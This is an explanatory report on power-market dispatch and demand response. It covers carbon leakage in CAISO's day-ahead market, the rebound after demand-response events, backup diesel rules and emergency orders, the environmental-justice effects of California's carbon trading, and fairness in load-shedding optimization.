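The amounts are still small. CAISO's *Extended Day-Ahead Market Performance July Report* (2026) gives a maximum of 525 MW credited in any hour of July, about 1% of the month's highest demand forecast for California. The carbon part of California's price averaged about $8.90/MWh in July and peaked at $26.90. California was a net exporter in May and June and a net importer in July, so the summer heat may explain the rise in credits that month.

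When the optimizer can freely choose which plants to credit, it tends to favor hydro and wind, so the large share of gas is a good sign. But gas would also have a large share if the reference pass had no effect and the owners of clean plants had not opted in, which Bushnell and colleagues said was true of most of them in the real-time market. The gas credits could also hide secondary dispatch of the 400 MW kind, with a coal plant in PacifiCorp East replacing gas that would have run anyway.

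Neither report estimates leakage. CAISO could estimate it from data it already has, by comparing each credited plant's final output with its output in the reference pass. If a gas plant received 100 MW of credit and its output rose by 100 MW, the credit matches real generation. If its output didn't rise, CAISO would have to look for the plant that generated the extra power instead.

### When a second state sets a carbon price

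Washington also has a carbon market, but California is still the only state whose carbon price the market software uses. The Washington Department of Ecology has told companies to apply its existing real-time rules to the day-ahead market in 2026, and to prepare for credits to specific plants from January 2027.

Until then, the state could count the same power twice. CAISO's *March 6, 2025, Cap-and-Invest Electricity Forum* (2025), a letter to the department, compares credits with e-tags, the electronic records of power transfers between areas. If demand in a Washington area rises by 10 MW and the market meets it with imports, the 10 MW appear in both sets of data, and adding the two sets would charge for 20 MW. The letter suggests using e-tags only for imports that exceed the credited amount.

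Two states with carbon prices will also compete for the same clean plants. If Washington charged $60 a tonne and California $40, the optimizer would credit the cleanest available imports to Washington, since that avoids the larger charge. Bushnell and colleagues point out that the state with the higher carbon price could then have the smaller carbon cost in its electricity price. Regulators therefore can't treat a small carbon cost in the electricity price as a sign of weak policy.

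Markets can also share a border. SPP, which runs the grid in much of the central US, has designed a competing western market called Markets+ with its own carbon rules. Brattle's *Enhancing GHG Accounting and Dispatch Support in CAISO and SPP Markets* (2025) identifies a need for consistent, system-wide data on who is responsible for which emissions and who can claim clean power.

### States with emissions limits and no carbon price

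Some western states limit emissions without pricing them, so the optimizer has no carbon price to add to a plant's cost. *Greenhouse Gas*, a CAISO issue paper (Gilbert, 2024), lists their rules. Oregon's two largest investor-owned utilities must cut emissions from a baseline by 80% by 2030, 90% by 2035 and 100% by 2040. New Mexico limits certain utilities to 400 pounds of CO2 per megawatt-hour (0.18 t) from 2023 and 200 pounds (0.09 t) by 2032.

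Many states assign a default emissions rate to power bought from the market, whatever its source, which is a problem for these utilities. Washington's rate is 0.437 t/MWh. At that rate, a New Mexico utility whose own plants emitted nothing could buy at most 41% of its power from the market under the 0.18 t/MWh limit, and 21% under the 0.09 t/MWh limit, even if the purchases were surplus solar.

CAISO and the market's users have worked on replacing the default with a report prepared after dispatch. The method adds up the output of the plants that a utility owns or has under contract, then subtracts whatever the market credited to a priced state so that the same output isn't counted twice. Any shortfall against the utility's demand counts at the average emission rate of the power that nobody else has claimed. Suppose a utility needs 100 MWh and has 60 MWh of wind and 20 MWh of gas at 0.4 t/MWh.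 If unclaimed power averages 0.5 t/MWh, the utility's emissions are 18 t, with 8 t from gas and 10 t from purchases. If the market credited 30 MWh of the wind to California, the utility would have to buy 50 MWh and its total would be 33 t.

CAISO's Department of Market Monitoring supports this report in *Comments on Greenhouse Gas Coordination July 21, 2025 Working Group Meeting* (2025) because the report doesn't change dispatch and so carries little risk. For the same reason, the report can't keep a utility under its limit. A utility close to the limit might schedule its own expensive clean plants in advance, even when a neighbor has cheaper clean power available. The department also notes that reporting some plants is optional, which makes the rate for unclaimed power less accurate.

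Oregon has asked for a solution inside the optimizer by 2030. Spewak describes one candidate, emission constrained dispatch, in which a state sets a maximum emissions rate for the power credited to it. The state could suspend the limit if meeting it became too expensive or threatened reliability, so it resembles the soft cap described earlier.

Such a limit can leak in the same way as a price. In the original two-state example, suppose C replaces its carbon price with a limit of 0.2 t/MWh. If the optimizer can freely choose which generation to credit to C, it credits hydro to C and runs coal for N, so C meets its limit and total emissions are 100 t. With a reference run, only coal and gas remain for C. Even gas emits 0.4 t/MWh, so no dispatch meets the limit. The proposal therefore requires the state to bring enough clean generation of its own to meet its limit.

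## Harm moved to other hours and to equipment without meters

A carbon rule that covers one state can miss emissions in neighboring states. Demand-response payments have narrower limits. They usually cover a few hours, called an event, and count only the power that passes through the customer's meter. An aggregator earns money for each kilowatt-hour its software removes within those limits, so the payment gives it no reason to avoid consumption that returns an hour later or a diesel engine that runs on the customer's side of the meter.

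### Cooling that comes back

When a thermostat program switches off an air conditioner, heat keeps entering the house and warms the air, walls and furniture. The air conditioner has to use electricity afterwards to remove that heat. Engineers call this later use rebound, or snapback.

Suppose the owner of a house keeps it at 24 °C on a 34 °C day. The house gains 0.3 kW of heat for each degree of difference between outdoors and indoors, or 3 kW in total, and it takes 4 kWh of heat to warm the house by one degree. The air conditioner removes three units of heat for each unit of electricity, so it draws 1 kW on average to hold the temperature. At full power it draws 3 kW.

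A three-hour event saves 3 kWh and lets the house warm by 2 °C. The air conditioner then runs at full power for about 77 minutes and uses 2.6 kWh more than it otherwise would. The program records a saving of 3 kWh, but only 0.4 kWh of that lasts, because a warmer house lets in less heat.

The earlier battery formula can be rewritten for any postponed use:

change in emissions per kWh cut = s × marginal rate when the use returns − marginal rate during the event

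Here s is the share of the energy that returns. It is about 0.85 for this house and 1 for a car, which needs the same amount of energy whenever it charges. For a battery, such as the Californian ones charged overnight, it is above 1.

An event at the house raises emissions if the marginal emissions rate afterwards is more than about 17% higher than during the event. In California, an event from 4 to 7 p.m. would push cooling into the dirtiest hour. At 0.35 kg/kWh during the event and 0.45 afterwards, each kilowatt-hour cut during the event would add about 0.03 kg of emissions.

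The return can also create a sharper peak. In 10,000 such houses the air conditioners normally switch on and off at different times, so about a third run at any moment, drawing 10 MW in total. After the event they all run at once and draw 30 MW for more than an hour.

Some programs cool houses before the event. This shifts some consumption earlier and reduces the rebound, and it can cut emissions if the earlier hours are sunny. It also inflates an hour-before baseline like CityLearn's.

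### What the trials measured

*Take the Load Off* (Bailey, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports a 17-month trial with about 1,000 Canadian households. A utility paid them to use less electricity during three-hour events, three or four times a month. Consumption during events fell by 26.3% in households where the utility controlled the heaters, water tanks and car chargers. Households that had to act themselves cut theirs by 5.3%, or 4.8% if they could do it by phone app. Roughly doubling the reward made no detectable difference.

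The average household used 1.8 kWh an hour, so the automatic cut comes to about 1.4 kWh per event. If households used all of that energy in the next hour instead, their consumption would be almost 80% above normal. That is an upper limit, since heaters make up only part of the energy they skip, but the equipment in the trial is the kind that catches up later. A household earned CA$1 for cutting 10% during the event, CA$2 for 30% and CA$3 for 50%, however much it used afterwards.

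The baseline was harder to exploit. It was the household's average consumption in the same hours of the previous five weekdays, excluding event days. The utility didn't tell customers the formula, and it gave notice 21 hours ahead, too late for them to inflate the baseline.

Each household also had its own random schedule of events. This makes one home's rebound easy to measure, because its evenings with and without an event are comparable. But a combined peak is hard to see, because the homes resume using power at different times, whereas they would resume together in a program that calls everyone at once.

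Blonz et al. (2025) studied a thermostat feature that automatically adjusts cooling in response to prices that vary by time of day. It cut compressor running time by about 44 minutes, or 88%, and lowered energy use over the whole day, so any cooling that moved to other hours was smaller than the saving, as in the example house. Emissions could still rise if the remaining cooling moved to hours with a high enough marginal emissions rate.

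Many trials focus on something other than rebound. Users TCP's *Encouraging customers to take up DR-enrolled smart thermostats* (2026) covers a trial by the Ontario utility Hydro One that set out to test whether better messages raise enrollment and how households respond during events. A regulator that wants to know the rebound also has to ask for data from the hours after the event.

### Britain's random delay for car chargers

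Car chargers can synchronize without any demand-response event, because many owners set them to start when a cheap tariff begins. Britain requires the chargers' own software to stagger the starts. Under the UK Government's *Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021*, in force since June 2022, a charger must by default wait for a random time of up to 600 seconds, chosen to the nearest second. It must be possible to adjust that maximum remotely, up to 1,800 seconds.

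The same UK Government regulations define weekday peak hours, which the chargers' default schedules are meant to avoid, as 8 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 10 p.m. If many chargers kept a default start time of 10 p.m., the peak-hour rule would make them start charging at the same time, though the random delay reduces this effect.

Suppose 1,000 cars each need two hours of charging at 7 kW. If owners plug them in at an even rate between 5 and 9 p.m. and charging starts immediately, at most 500 cars charge at the same time, drawing 3.5 MW. If they all wait until 10 p.m., they draw 7 MW. With the ten-minute delay, the load climbs to 7 MW by 10:10 and stays there until midnight. Even the half-hour maximum leaves the peak at 7 MW, because each car charges for much longer than the delay. Keeping the peak at 3.5 MW would require spreading the starts over four hours.

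The rule therefore gives power plants time to follow a surge, but doesn't protect a neighborhood transformer from overload. It also has almost no effect on emissions, because it moves the average start by only about five minutes.

Chargers that take part in demand response are exempt from the ten-minute delay, according to *Smart charge point regulations explained*, a guide by the charger manufacturer myenergi. The exemption makes sense because a grid operator may need a response within seconds, but it leaves the aggregator responsible for staggering the most tightly coordinated chargers. To cover these chargers, a regulator could limit the fleet's total power in the hours after an event, which would add a constraint to the aggregator's optimizer.

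An inspector can easily check the delay by starting a charger 50 times and timing each start with a stopwatch. The delays should average about 300 seconds if every value is equally likely. Checking a carbon price inside an aggregator's software requires far more access.

### An engine the meter cannot see

A factory that draws 1 MW from the grid can stop its machines, or it can start a 1 MW diesel generator and keep them running. Its grid meter shows the same drop either way. Large diesel engines burn very roughly 30 cents of fuel per kilowatt-hour, so running one would be profitable at the CA$1.11 that the Canadian trial paid for each kilowatt-hour in a 50% cut.

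The table compares three customers who each cut 1 MWh at the grid meter. During the event the marginal plant burns gas and emits 0.4 t/MWh. The office postpones its cooling, and 0.85 MWh returns at night, when coal at 1.0 t/MWh is the marginal plant. The factory runs a diesel engine that emits 0.7 t/MWh. The shop turns off lights it doesn't need.

| Customer | Grid meter, event only (t) | Grid meter, whole day (t) | Whole site, event only (t) | Whole site, whole day (t) |
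|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office, postponed cooling | −0.40 | +0.45 | −0.40 | +0.45 |
| Factory, diesel engine | −0.40 | −0.40 | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| Shop, lights off | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.40 |

All three get the same score and payment under the usual measurement. Extending the measurement to the whole day reveals only the office's harm, and moving its boundary from the grid meter to the site reveals only the factory's. Whether emissions rise or fall depends on the grid; if gas were also the marginal plant at night, the office's cooling would save 0.06 t.

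The figures also understate the engine's harm because they cover only carbon dioxide. Backup engines emit other pollutants, including formaldehyde, that federal regulators associate with cancer and respiratory problems, and those pollutants affect people who live nearby.

### California's ban and how the state checks it

*Section 380.5* of the California Public Utilities Code requires the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to set rules for using backup generation in demand response and to collect data to verify compliance. In its 2016 *Decision Adopting Guidance for Future Demand Response Portfolios*, the CPUC dropped an earlier requirement to collect data on fossil-fuel backup generators and moved to a ban instead. The banned fuels include diesel, natural gas, gasoline, propane and liquefied petroleum gas, according to the utility Southern California Edison. Customers may keep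 such a generator but may not use it to reduce their grid consumption during a demand-response event.

As the first step in verification, the CPUC requires business customers to attest in their contracts whether the site has a banned generator. A customer that has to run one for safety, health or operational reasons can instead accept a default adjustment value, which is a standard correction.

A verification administrator, the consultancy Resource Innovations, audits customers of the three large private utilities and of independent aggregators. For customers who say they own a generator but won't use it during demand-response events, the CPUC approved a pilot that put meters and data loggers at 10% of the sites. PG&E's *Advice 6871-E* (2023), a joint utility filing, describes a next stage in which the audit would include monitoring a random selection of these customers from 2024, using a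 stock of 60 data loggers. The utilities have proposed letting customers ask to use a generator's on-board meter instead.

If each logger covers one customer and catches every violation, 60 loggers have about a 95% chance of catching at least one violator when one customer in 20 breaks the ban, but only about a 45% chance when one in 100 does. Customers also know that the logger is there, so those being monitored may comply better than the rest.

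The larger gap is that these loggers go only to customers who admitted to owning a generator. Finding the others requires an independent list of engines, which may not exist. In Massachusetts, Applied Economics Clinic's *Assessment of Backup Diesel Generators in Massachusetts* (2021) found that emissions inventories largely left out backup diesels and that owners often failed to report them. (A fuel-cell maker, whose products compete with diesels, appears to have commissioned the study.)

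The state can also lift the ban when the grid is short of power. During the September 2022 heatwave, the governor ordered that running a backup generator on any day with a grid emergency watch or alert would count as emergency use, according to the California Energy Commission's *Demand Side Grid Support Program Guideline Advisory* (2022). The wording covers whole days, although a shortage may last only a few evening hours. In *Opening Testimony of Sahm White*, White argued for the Sierra Club that the state's emergency program should call on backup generators only after everything else, and should monitor and publish their use.

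### The federal limits and the 2015 ruling

Federal air rules let emergency engines run without emission controls during real emergencies. The dispute is over how many other hours they may run, especially when their owners are paid to run them. The table follows the D.C. Circuit's *Delaware Department of Natural Resources and Environmental Control v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2015).

| Year of rule | Uncontrolled running allowed outside real emergencies and maintenance |
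|---|---|
| 2004 | 50 hours a year |
| 2008 | The same 50 hours, but not to earn income by supplying power |
| 2010 | 15 hours a year of demand response when a blackout threatens |
| 2013 | 100 hours a year of demand response, in a serious grid alert or when voltage or frequency is 5% off |

The court struck down the 100-hour exemption. Opponents had argued that engines without emission controls are cheap, so they can underbid power plants in capacity markets, which pay suppliers in advance to be available. They said that power plants then lose income and investors build fewer of them, so shortages become more common and the engines run more. Some of the opponents owned competing plants and stood to gain, but PJM's independent market monitor also told the EPA that the exemption would harm reliability. Backup generators made up nearly 15% of PJM's demand response at the time.

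The EPA replied that energy markets were outside its responsibilities, and the judges held that administrative law "does not permit such a dodge." They also found a factual error in the EPA's justification for the longer limit, which relied on a PJM rule that resources be available for 60 hours a year. PJM had explained that aggregators could meet the rule by combining engines, such as four available for 15 hours each.

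The ruling faulted the EPA for not answering the argument but did not find that the cycle was real. The D.C. Circuit (2016) then put the decision into effect and left the rest of the 2013 rule in force.

### Data centers and the emergency orders of 2026

The rules that remained allow engines to run for pay for 50 hours a year to address local grid problems, under conditions listed in EPA's *Use of Backup Generators to Maintain the Reliability of the Electric Grid* (2025). During those hours, the engine may run only when the local grid operator calls on it to prevent a voltage collapse or an overloaded line, following an established reliability protocol. The power may serve only the site or the local network, and the owner must record who gave the instruction and under which standard.

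The fact sheet gives the example of Duke Energy's PowerShare Mandatory 50 program, which calls on engines for "local energy emergencies" as well as for line limits. If that phrase came to include an ordinary shortage of generation across a utility's territory, engines could run under the 50-hour allowance for much of what the court had ruled out under the 100-hour one. According to Sidley's *EPA Clarifies Rules for Backup Generator Use* (2025), the guidance isn't binding, but the law firm sees it as a flexible approach that matters to data centers.

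States are also adding mandates. A law reported by Utility Dive in June 2026 directs Dominion Energy and Appalachian Power, which serve the world's densest cluster of data centers, to create demand-response programs for customers of 25 MW or more. The law aims to shift these customers' peak use to on-site power, but the federal 50-hour limit still applies to their emergency engines.

That limit doesn't apply under a federal emergency order. In January 2026 the Department of Energy used section 202(c), the authority behind the Campbell coal plant orders, to let PJM direct data centers and other large customers to run their backup generation (*PJM Interconnection (PJM) Order No. 202-26-06*, 2026). EPA's *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers* treats running under the spring and summer orders as emergency use, which has no cap on hours and doesn't count toward the 50. The Environmental Protection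 Network, an advocacy group, says federal actions let on-site generators emit dangerous pollutants with fewer checks (Freedman, *Data center backup power contributes to health risks*, 2026).

The Department of Energy's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A* (2026), issued on 3 July, allows PJM to use the engines only as a last resort before cutting off customers, or while doing so. Hospitals, emergency call centers, water plants and similar sites are exempt. Within one day, PJM must send the department a list of the engines it called on, which would give auditors a better record than most demand-response programs produce.

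Souder (2026), writing for PJM in mid-October in *Providing Reliable Electricity in a New Reality*, reported that the department had just issued its ninth such order of the year and that PJM had not yet used this power to call on any engines. It nearly had to on the evening of 2 July, the day demand reached a record of about 168,000 MW.

### The reliability case for the engines

The effects of a last-resort call should be compared with those of a blackout, rather than with a normal evening when the engines stay off. If PJM had been 1,000 MW short for two hours that evening, it would have had to cut off about 500,000 homes drawing 2 kW each, in a heatwave. Diesel engines could have covered the gap by generating 2,000 MWh, emitting about 1,400 t of CO2. Most people would accept those emissions to avoid the blackout. The EPA also reports Duke's argument that rotating blackouts would start the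 backup generators in the affected area anyway.

Delaware told the court that it was vital to avoid extra nitrogen oxides, which help form ozone, "especially on high electricity demand days". The grid needs the engines on those same days. At least 90% of the pollution behind Delaware's failure to meet air standards came from other states.

The case for engines is also weaker if planners count on them in advance, because the engines may then replace the power plant, battery or real cut in consumption that would have prevented the shortage. The July order guards against this by stating that no engine it covers counts as a capacity resource. A program that enrolls and pays engines ahead of time lacks this safeguard unless its regulator adds one.

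PJM called on demand response on 15 days in 2025 and 2026, compared with eight in the previous ten years. Souder blames growing demand from data centers, slow construction and maintenance outages, so the increase doesn't confirm the cycle that the court heard about. But more frequent calls bring the engines closer to routine use. If each of the nine days in 2026 had included a four-hour call, an engine that ran for all of them would have used 36 of its 50 hours.

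## Harm moved to other people: pollution, discomfort, bills and outages

A factory that runs a backup diesel engine to lower its measured demand can pollute the air of the houses next door. Ordinary dispatch also moves harm from one group to another. In the two-plant example, a carbon price of $30 a tonne cuts emissions from 580 t to 460 t by doubling the gas plant's output. This gives people downwind of the coal plant cleaner air but doubles the exhaust reaching people downwind of the gas plant. An objective made up of cost, carbon and reliability leaves out who breathes the exhaust, which customers sit in hot rooms during demand-response events, who pays for other people's batteries, and whose power goes off in a shortage.

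### Local air pollution: the dispute over California's carbon market

Burning fuel releases carbon dioxide and pollutants that harm people nearby, such as fine particles (PM2.5), nitrogen oxides and sulfur dioxide. California's cap-and-trade program, which began in 2013, covers only greenhouse gases. Large emitters must hand in an allowance for each tonne they emit and may buy allowances from one another, so a refinery can keep polluting if another company can cut emissions more cheaply. Residents' groups feared that the refineries and power plants that bought allowances instead of cutting emissions would be near poor neighborhoods. The state calls a neighborhood disadvantaged if it ranks in the worst quarter on a combined score for pollution and social vulnerability.

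Cushing, Blaustein-Rejto and colleagues (2018), in *Carbon trading, co-pollutants, and environmental equity*, compared each facility's emissions in 2011–12 with those in 2013–15 and looked at who lived within 2.5 miles. Greenhouse gas emissions rose at 52% of the facilities. Of the neighborhoods where both greenhouse gases and fine particles rose, 54% were disadvantaged, compared with 31% of those where greenhouse gases fell. California's total greenhouse gas emissions still fell, mainly because the state bought less coal power from other states.

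The second leading study, Hernandez-Cortes and Meng's *Do Environmental Markets Cause Environmental Injustice?* (2020), came to the opposite conclusion. They compared 106 regulated facilities with 227 that were too small for the program, and attributed the break in their relative trends after 2013 to the carbon market. They then used a weather model to trace where the pollution went. In the latest version, they estimate that the program cut the regulated facilities' emissions by 3% to 9% a year, depending on the pollutant, and that the gap in pollution from these facilities between disadvantaged and other areas narrowed by 6% to 10% a year.

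The two studies disagree partly because they cover different facilities. Hernandez-Cortes and Meng left out power plants and refineries, because other climate rules affect them and because a nuclear plant in southern California closed in 2013, which probably made gas plants run more. Leaving them out makes the causal estimate cleaner, but the excluded sectors produce three-quarters of the emissions the program regulates, according to *Environmental Justice and Carbon Pricing* (Boyce, Ash and Ranalli, 2023). Cushing and colleagues included these sectors but had no comparison group, so they can't separate the carbon market's effect from that of the nuclear closure.

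The studies also differ in how they handle variation between facilities. Hernandez-Cortes and Meng estimated one percentage cut and applied it to every regulated facility. If a plant near a disadvantaged neighborhood emits 100 t of particles and one elsewhere emits 50 t, a 10% cut at both narrows the gap from 50 t to 45 t, and any common cut would narrow it. But if the first plant buys allowances and cuts nothing while the second cuts 20%, the average cut is still 10% and the gap widens to 60 t. This is the central objection in *Up in the Air* (Pastor, Ash and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by members of Cushing's team. Hernandez-Cortes and Meng checked whether larger emitters responded differently and found no meaningful difference, but that doesn't test whether facilities near disadvantaged neighborhoods did.

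Hernandez-Cortes and Meng have the better method for tracing where pollution travels, because they use a weather model. Wind carries pollution well beyond a 2.5-mile circle, and their results became unstable when they replaced the model with circles.

Later work has narrowed the disagreement somewhat. *Environmental Justice Options in California's Cap-and-Trade Program* (Roedner Sutter and Fowlie, 2025) reports that when Ash and Pastor re-ran the comparison with different control groups, the estimated yearly cut in greenhouse gases fell from 9% to 3.2%, and the cut in nitrogen oxides fell from 3% to zero. Sheriff's *California's GHG Cap-and-Trade Program* (2024) found that minority communities had a relative reduction in exposure to toxic air pollutants. An update by Pastor and colleagues, covering the years through 2017, found that disadvantaged neighborhoods mostly improved, but less than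 others.

Burtraw and Roy (2023), in *How Would Facility-Specific Emissions Caps Affect the California Carbon Market?*, found that greenhouse gas emissions at regulated facilities fell by 21% in disadvantaged communities and by 13.8% elsewhere between 2013 and 2020. Both percentages are based on total tonnes, so a few deep cuts at large plants can outweigh increases at many others. Within the power sector, however, plants in disadvantaged communities cut emissions more slowly than similar plants elsewhere.

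The evidence doesn't show that carbon trading widened pollution gaps overall, and the best evidence that it narrowed them doesn't cover power plants. Emissions did rise at some individual plants. Boyce and colleagues list a gas plant in El Segundo, with about 350,000 people living within five miles, whose carbon emissions rose by 119.5% in the program's first five years. Its nitrogen oxide emissions rose by 28.7% and its fine particle emissions fell by 77.8%, so its carbon emissions would have been a poor guide to the air its neighbors breathed.

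### Pricing health damage in dispatch

An optimizer can count local pollution directly instead of using carbon as a proxy. The common textbook approach, as in *Green Economic Load Dispatch* (2025), multiplies emissions by a single penalty factor, like the carbon price described earlier, so a tonne counts the same whichever plant emits it. *Dynamic Smart Charging Through Integrated Agent-based Simulation and Optimization Modeling* (2026), a study of car charging in Texas, values each pollutant separately, at $140 a tonne for CO2, $4,750 for nitrogen oxides and $16,600 for sulfur dioxide.

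Suppose the coal plant in the two-plant example emits 1 kg of sulfur dioxide and 0.7 kg of nitrogen oxides per megawatt-hour, and the gas plant emits 0.4 kg of nitrogen oxides. At the Texas values, the health damage is about $20/MWh for coal and $2/MWh for gas. Including this damage but no carbon price brings coal to $45/MWh and gas to $42/MWh, so gas runs first.

These values still ignore location. If the gas plant is upwind of a crowded district where each kilogram does four times the average damage, its health cost is about $8/MWh. Gas then counts as $48/MWh, and coal runs first. The damage also depends on the weather and existing air quality. *Health-Informed Computing* (2024) calls the health damage per unit of electricity the "health price" and notes that carbon intensity may not capture it.

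*Multi-Objective Transmission Expansion* (2023) estimates the damage from each power plant in New England separately. It uses an air-quality model to link each plant's emissions to particle concentrations at each place downwind, and values each resulting death at $9 million. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (2026) uses $11.3 million per death. The higher value raises every health price by about a quarter, so an auditor should ask which value was used as well as which air-quality model.

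The turbine study also shows that some health models are unsuitable for protecting particular groups. One of the models it compared estimates the damage per tonne emitted but not where the harmed people live. An optimizer could use that model to lower total damage, but it wouldn't show who bears the rest.

### Discomfort and heat

Aggregators count discomfort only as what they pay for it, so their software can call on poorer customers more often. Suppose two tenants face the same risk from heat, but the poorer one accepts $1 per event and the other wants $3. Software that minimizes payments calls on the poorer tenant every time. After 15 three-hour events, that tenant has earned $15 for 45 hours in a warmer home, and the other has not been called on.

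How much a home warms also depends on how quickly it lets in heat. The house in the earlier air-conditioning example warms by 2 °C during a three-hour event, to 26 °C. A house that lets in heat twice as fast would warm by about 3.6 °C, to nearly 28 °C. Scientific American notes that renters often can't reduce this heat gain, because landlords have little incentive to pay for insulation.

Trials usually report averages across all customers, but White and Sintov's *Health and financial impacts of demand-side response measures differ across sociodemographic groups* compares households by characteristics such as age and disability. The data came from a utility's survey of customers in a pilot of time-of-use rates, which charge more at peak hours, according to Ohio State University's *Demand-based billing disproportionately increases costs, compromises health for some users*. White and Sintov's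 summary, *Varied health and financial impacts of time-of-use energy rates across sociodemographic groups*, reports that elderly and disabled people had larger bill increases and worse health outcomes under some of the rates. One likely reason is that people who are home all day or depend on medical equipment can safely postpone less of their electricity use.

White and Sintov also worry about low-income households, which may already have to choose between electricity and food, though this is a general concern about the rates, not a measured effect. Sintov cautioned that the study covered one pilot in one place during one season. It is still good evidence against judging a tariff by its average effect. For example, if 900 households each save $2 a month and 100 households with a disabled member each pay $10 more, the average household saves 80 cents a month.

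### Bills: who gets the batteries and who pays

The California Public Utilities Commission's *2024 AB 2143 Distributed Energy Resources Report* counts 5,704 batteries installed in 2024 under the state's customer-funded subsidy program, of which 110 (under 2%) went to low-income households or disadvantaged communities. That share looks too low, because the same report's data put about 21% of all home solar and battery systems installed that year in disadvantaged communities. The 110 may include only batteries that received a special low-income subsidy.

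The spending figures are probably more reliable. The program spent or reserved $28.6 million for projects in 2024, and $2 million, or 7%, went to low-income projects, although its budget set aside $21.5 million for them. The customer-funded part of the program closed at the end of 2025. A newer fund for low-income households, which pays for solar panels as well as batteries, had allocated all its money by November 2025, so low demand doesn't seem to explain the earlier figures. The newer subsidy covers most of the cost, which probably matters a great deal to households that can't pay thousands of dollars up front.

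Tariffs also shift costs between customers. Suppose ten households share $1,000 of network costs in proportion to the electricity they buy, and each pays $100. Two of them install solar panels and halve their purchases. The network still costs $1,000, so those two now pay $56 each and the other eight pay $111 each. The commission estimates that California's solar tariffs moved about $7 billion onto customers without rooftop solar in 2024.

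The commission attributes $1.2 billion of this to systems in disadvantaged communities, but that figure is rough. It applied those systems' share of the capacity installed in 2024 under the new tariff to a total that includes older systems on more generous terms and covers businesses as well as homes.

The new tariff, which applies to customers who sought a connection after April 2023, pays more for power exported when demand is high. This makes a battery more valuable to the grid and to its owner, but the largest benefits go to people who own a roof and can finance a battery. In 2024, for the first time in the report's five years of data, outside companies owned more of the new systems in disadvantaged communities than residents did, so some of the savings presumably go to those companies.

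### Outages: whose power goes off

When a storm damages the grid, operators may have to cut off some customers to keep the rest of the system running. Sundar, Deka and Bent (2023), in *Fairly Extreme*, describe the usual optimization problem:

minimize Σ dᵢ

subject to the limits of the remaining lines and plants

Here dᵢ is the demand cut at location i, in megawatts. The objective is the total cut, so the software can put every cut in one place.

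For example, suppose a line is overloaded by 30 MW. Cutting 1 MW in district A relieves it by 1 MW, while cutting 1 MW in district B relieves it by only 0.5 MW, because half of B's power arrives by another route. The smallest total cut that clears the overload is 30 MW, all in A. Equal cuts need 20 MW in each district, or 40 MW in all. Sundar and colleagues define the price of fairness as the relative increase in the total cut, which here is 10 ÷ 30, or 33%.

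They compare two ways of spreading the cuts. An operator can change the objective, for example by minimizing the largest single cut, which gives 20 MW each. Or the operator can keep the objective and add a constraint:

(1 − ε + ε√n) × √(Σ dᵢ²) ≤ Σ dᵢ

At ε = 0 the constraint has no effect, and at ε = 1 it requires equal cuts. At ε = 0.5 the optimizer cuts 26.8 MW at location A and 6.5 MW at location B, and the price of fairness is about 11%, which in this example is a third of the price at ε = 1. Sundar and colleagues prove that the total cut never falls as ε rises, and that setting ε too high can leave the optimizer with no solution.

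If the only problem is a shortage of generation and no line is full, every distribution of the cuts gives the same total, so sharing them fairly doesn't increase it. *Equity-aware Load Shedding Optimization* (2024) adds a measure of inequality to the optimization problem and reports that spreading the cuts may slightly increase the total, while no single location suffers too much.

However, both methods can define fairness badly. If cuts are measured in megawatts, a 20 MW cut counts the same in a town that uses 20 MW as in a city that uses 200 MW, although the town loses all its power and the city loses a tenth. Measuring cuts as a share of demand would fix that but would still treat a dialysis patient's home like an empty one. Operators can give critical customers a higher weight in the objective, but Sundar and colleagues point out that weights set priorities and don't make the distribution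 fair.

### Three ways to encode the effect on a group

To see how these choices work for air pollution, suppose that in the two-plant example 400,000 people live in a valley downwind of the coal plant and 80,000 live in a district downwind of the gas plant. Coal does $20 of health damage per megawatt-hour, all in the valley, and gas does $8, all in the district.

| Rule | Coal, gas (MW) | Cost | CO2 | Total health damage | Damage per person, valley | Damage per person, district |
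|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least cost | 500, 200 | $20,500 | 580 t | $11,600 | 2.5¢ | 2.0¢ |
| Carbon price of $30/t | 300, 400 | $23,500 | 460 t | $9,200 | 1.5¢ | 4.0¢ |
| Same price, with a limit of 3¢ in the district | 400, 300 | $22,000 | 520 t | $10,400 | 2.0¢ | 3.0¢ |
| Lowest burden for the worst-off group | 467, 233 | $21,000 | 560 t | $11,200 | 2.3¢ | 2.3¢ |

The carbon price lowers both emissions and total health damage by about a fifth, but it doubles the district's burden. Over a full year of such hours, the increase would be about $175 per person.

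Adding a health price for each plant would not change this. With the carbon price included, coal would count as $75 and gas as $60, so gas would still run first. A health price lowers the total damage, and it treats a dollar of damage the same no matter who suffers it.

A limit per group protects the district. It adds one constraint for each group g:

Σ hᵢg pᵢ ≤ Lg

Here hᵢg is the damage that a megawatt-hour from plant i does to group g, and Lg is the most damage the group may bear. The limit reduces the district's burden from 4¢ to 3¢, but the valley's rises from 1.5¢ to 2¢ and emissions rise by 60 t. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends partly on facts outside the table, such as whether the district's residents already live beside a refinery and a freeway.

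The objective in the last row of the table minimizes the burden of whichever group is worse off. The software does this by minimizing a new variable z that must be at least as large as every group's burden. Both groups end up at 2.3¢, but the objective does not include carbon, and the result avoids only 20 t. A legislature that wants lower emissions would have to combine this objective with a carbon price or a cap.

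Burtraw and Roy estimated that regulated facilities in California's disadvantaged communities would have emitted 29.3 million tonnes less CO2 from 2013 to 2020 if the state's carbon market had required each of them to cut emissions at least as fast as the statewide cap. Other companies could have used the allowances this freed up, so the state would have had to withdraw some. For 2024, Burtraw and Roy estimated that it would need to withdraw about 2 million, or 0.72% of the supply, which would raise the allowance price by about 3.3% later in the decade. Roedner Sutter and Fowlie caution that the estimate is based on past years and that limits could cost more as the cap tightens.

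Other evidence suggests that modest protection costs little. Boyce and colleagues cite a simulation of a 20% cut in US power-sector carbon emissions, in which adding goals for clean air and for overburdened communities raised costs by at most 5%. The health benefits were worth more than twice the added cost.

But a facility cap on greenhouse gases still uses carbon as a proxy for local pollution. According to Roedner Sutter and Fowlie, 30% of California's reporting facilities cut greenhouse gases between 2013 and 2020 while their sulfur dioxide emissions rose. A filter on the gas plant in the example could protect the district without bringing back any coal. Burtraw and Roy agree that regulating local pollutants directly would be better, but note that decades of such regulation haven't fixed the problem in disadvantaged communities.

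### Objection: the data are missing or private

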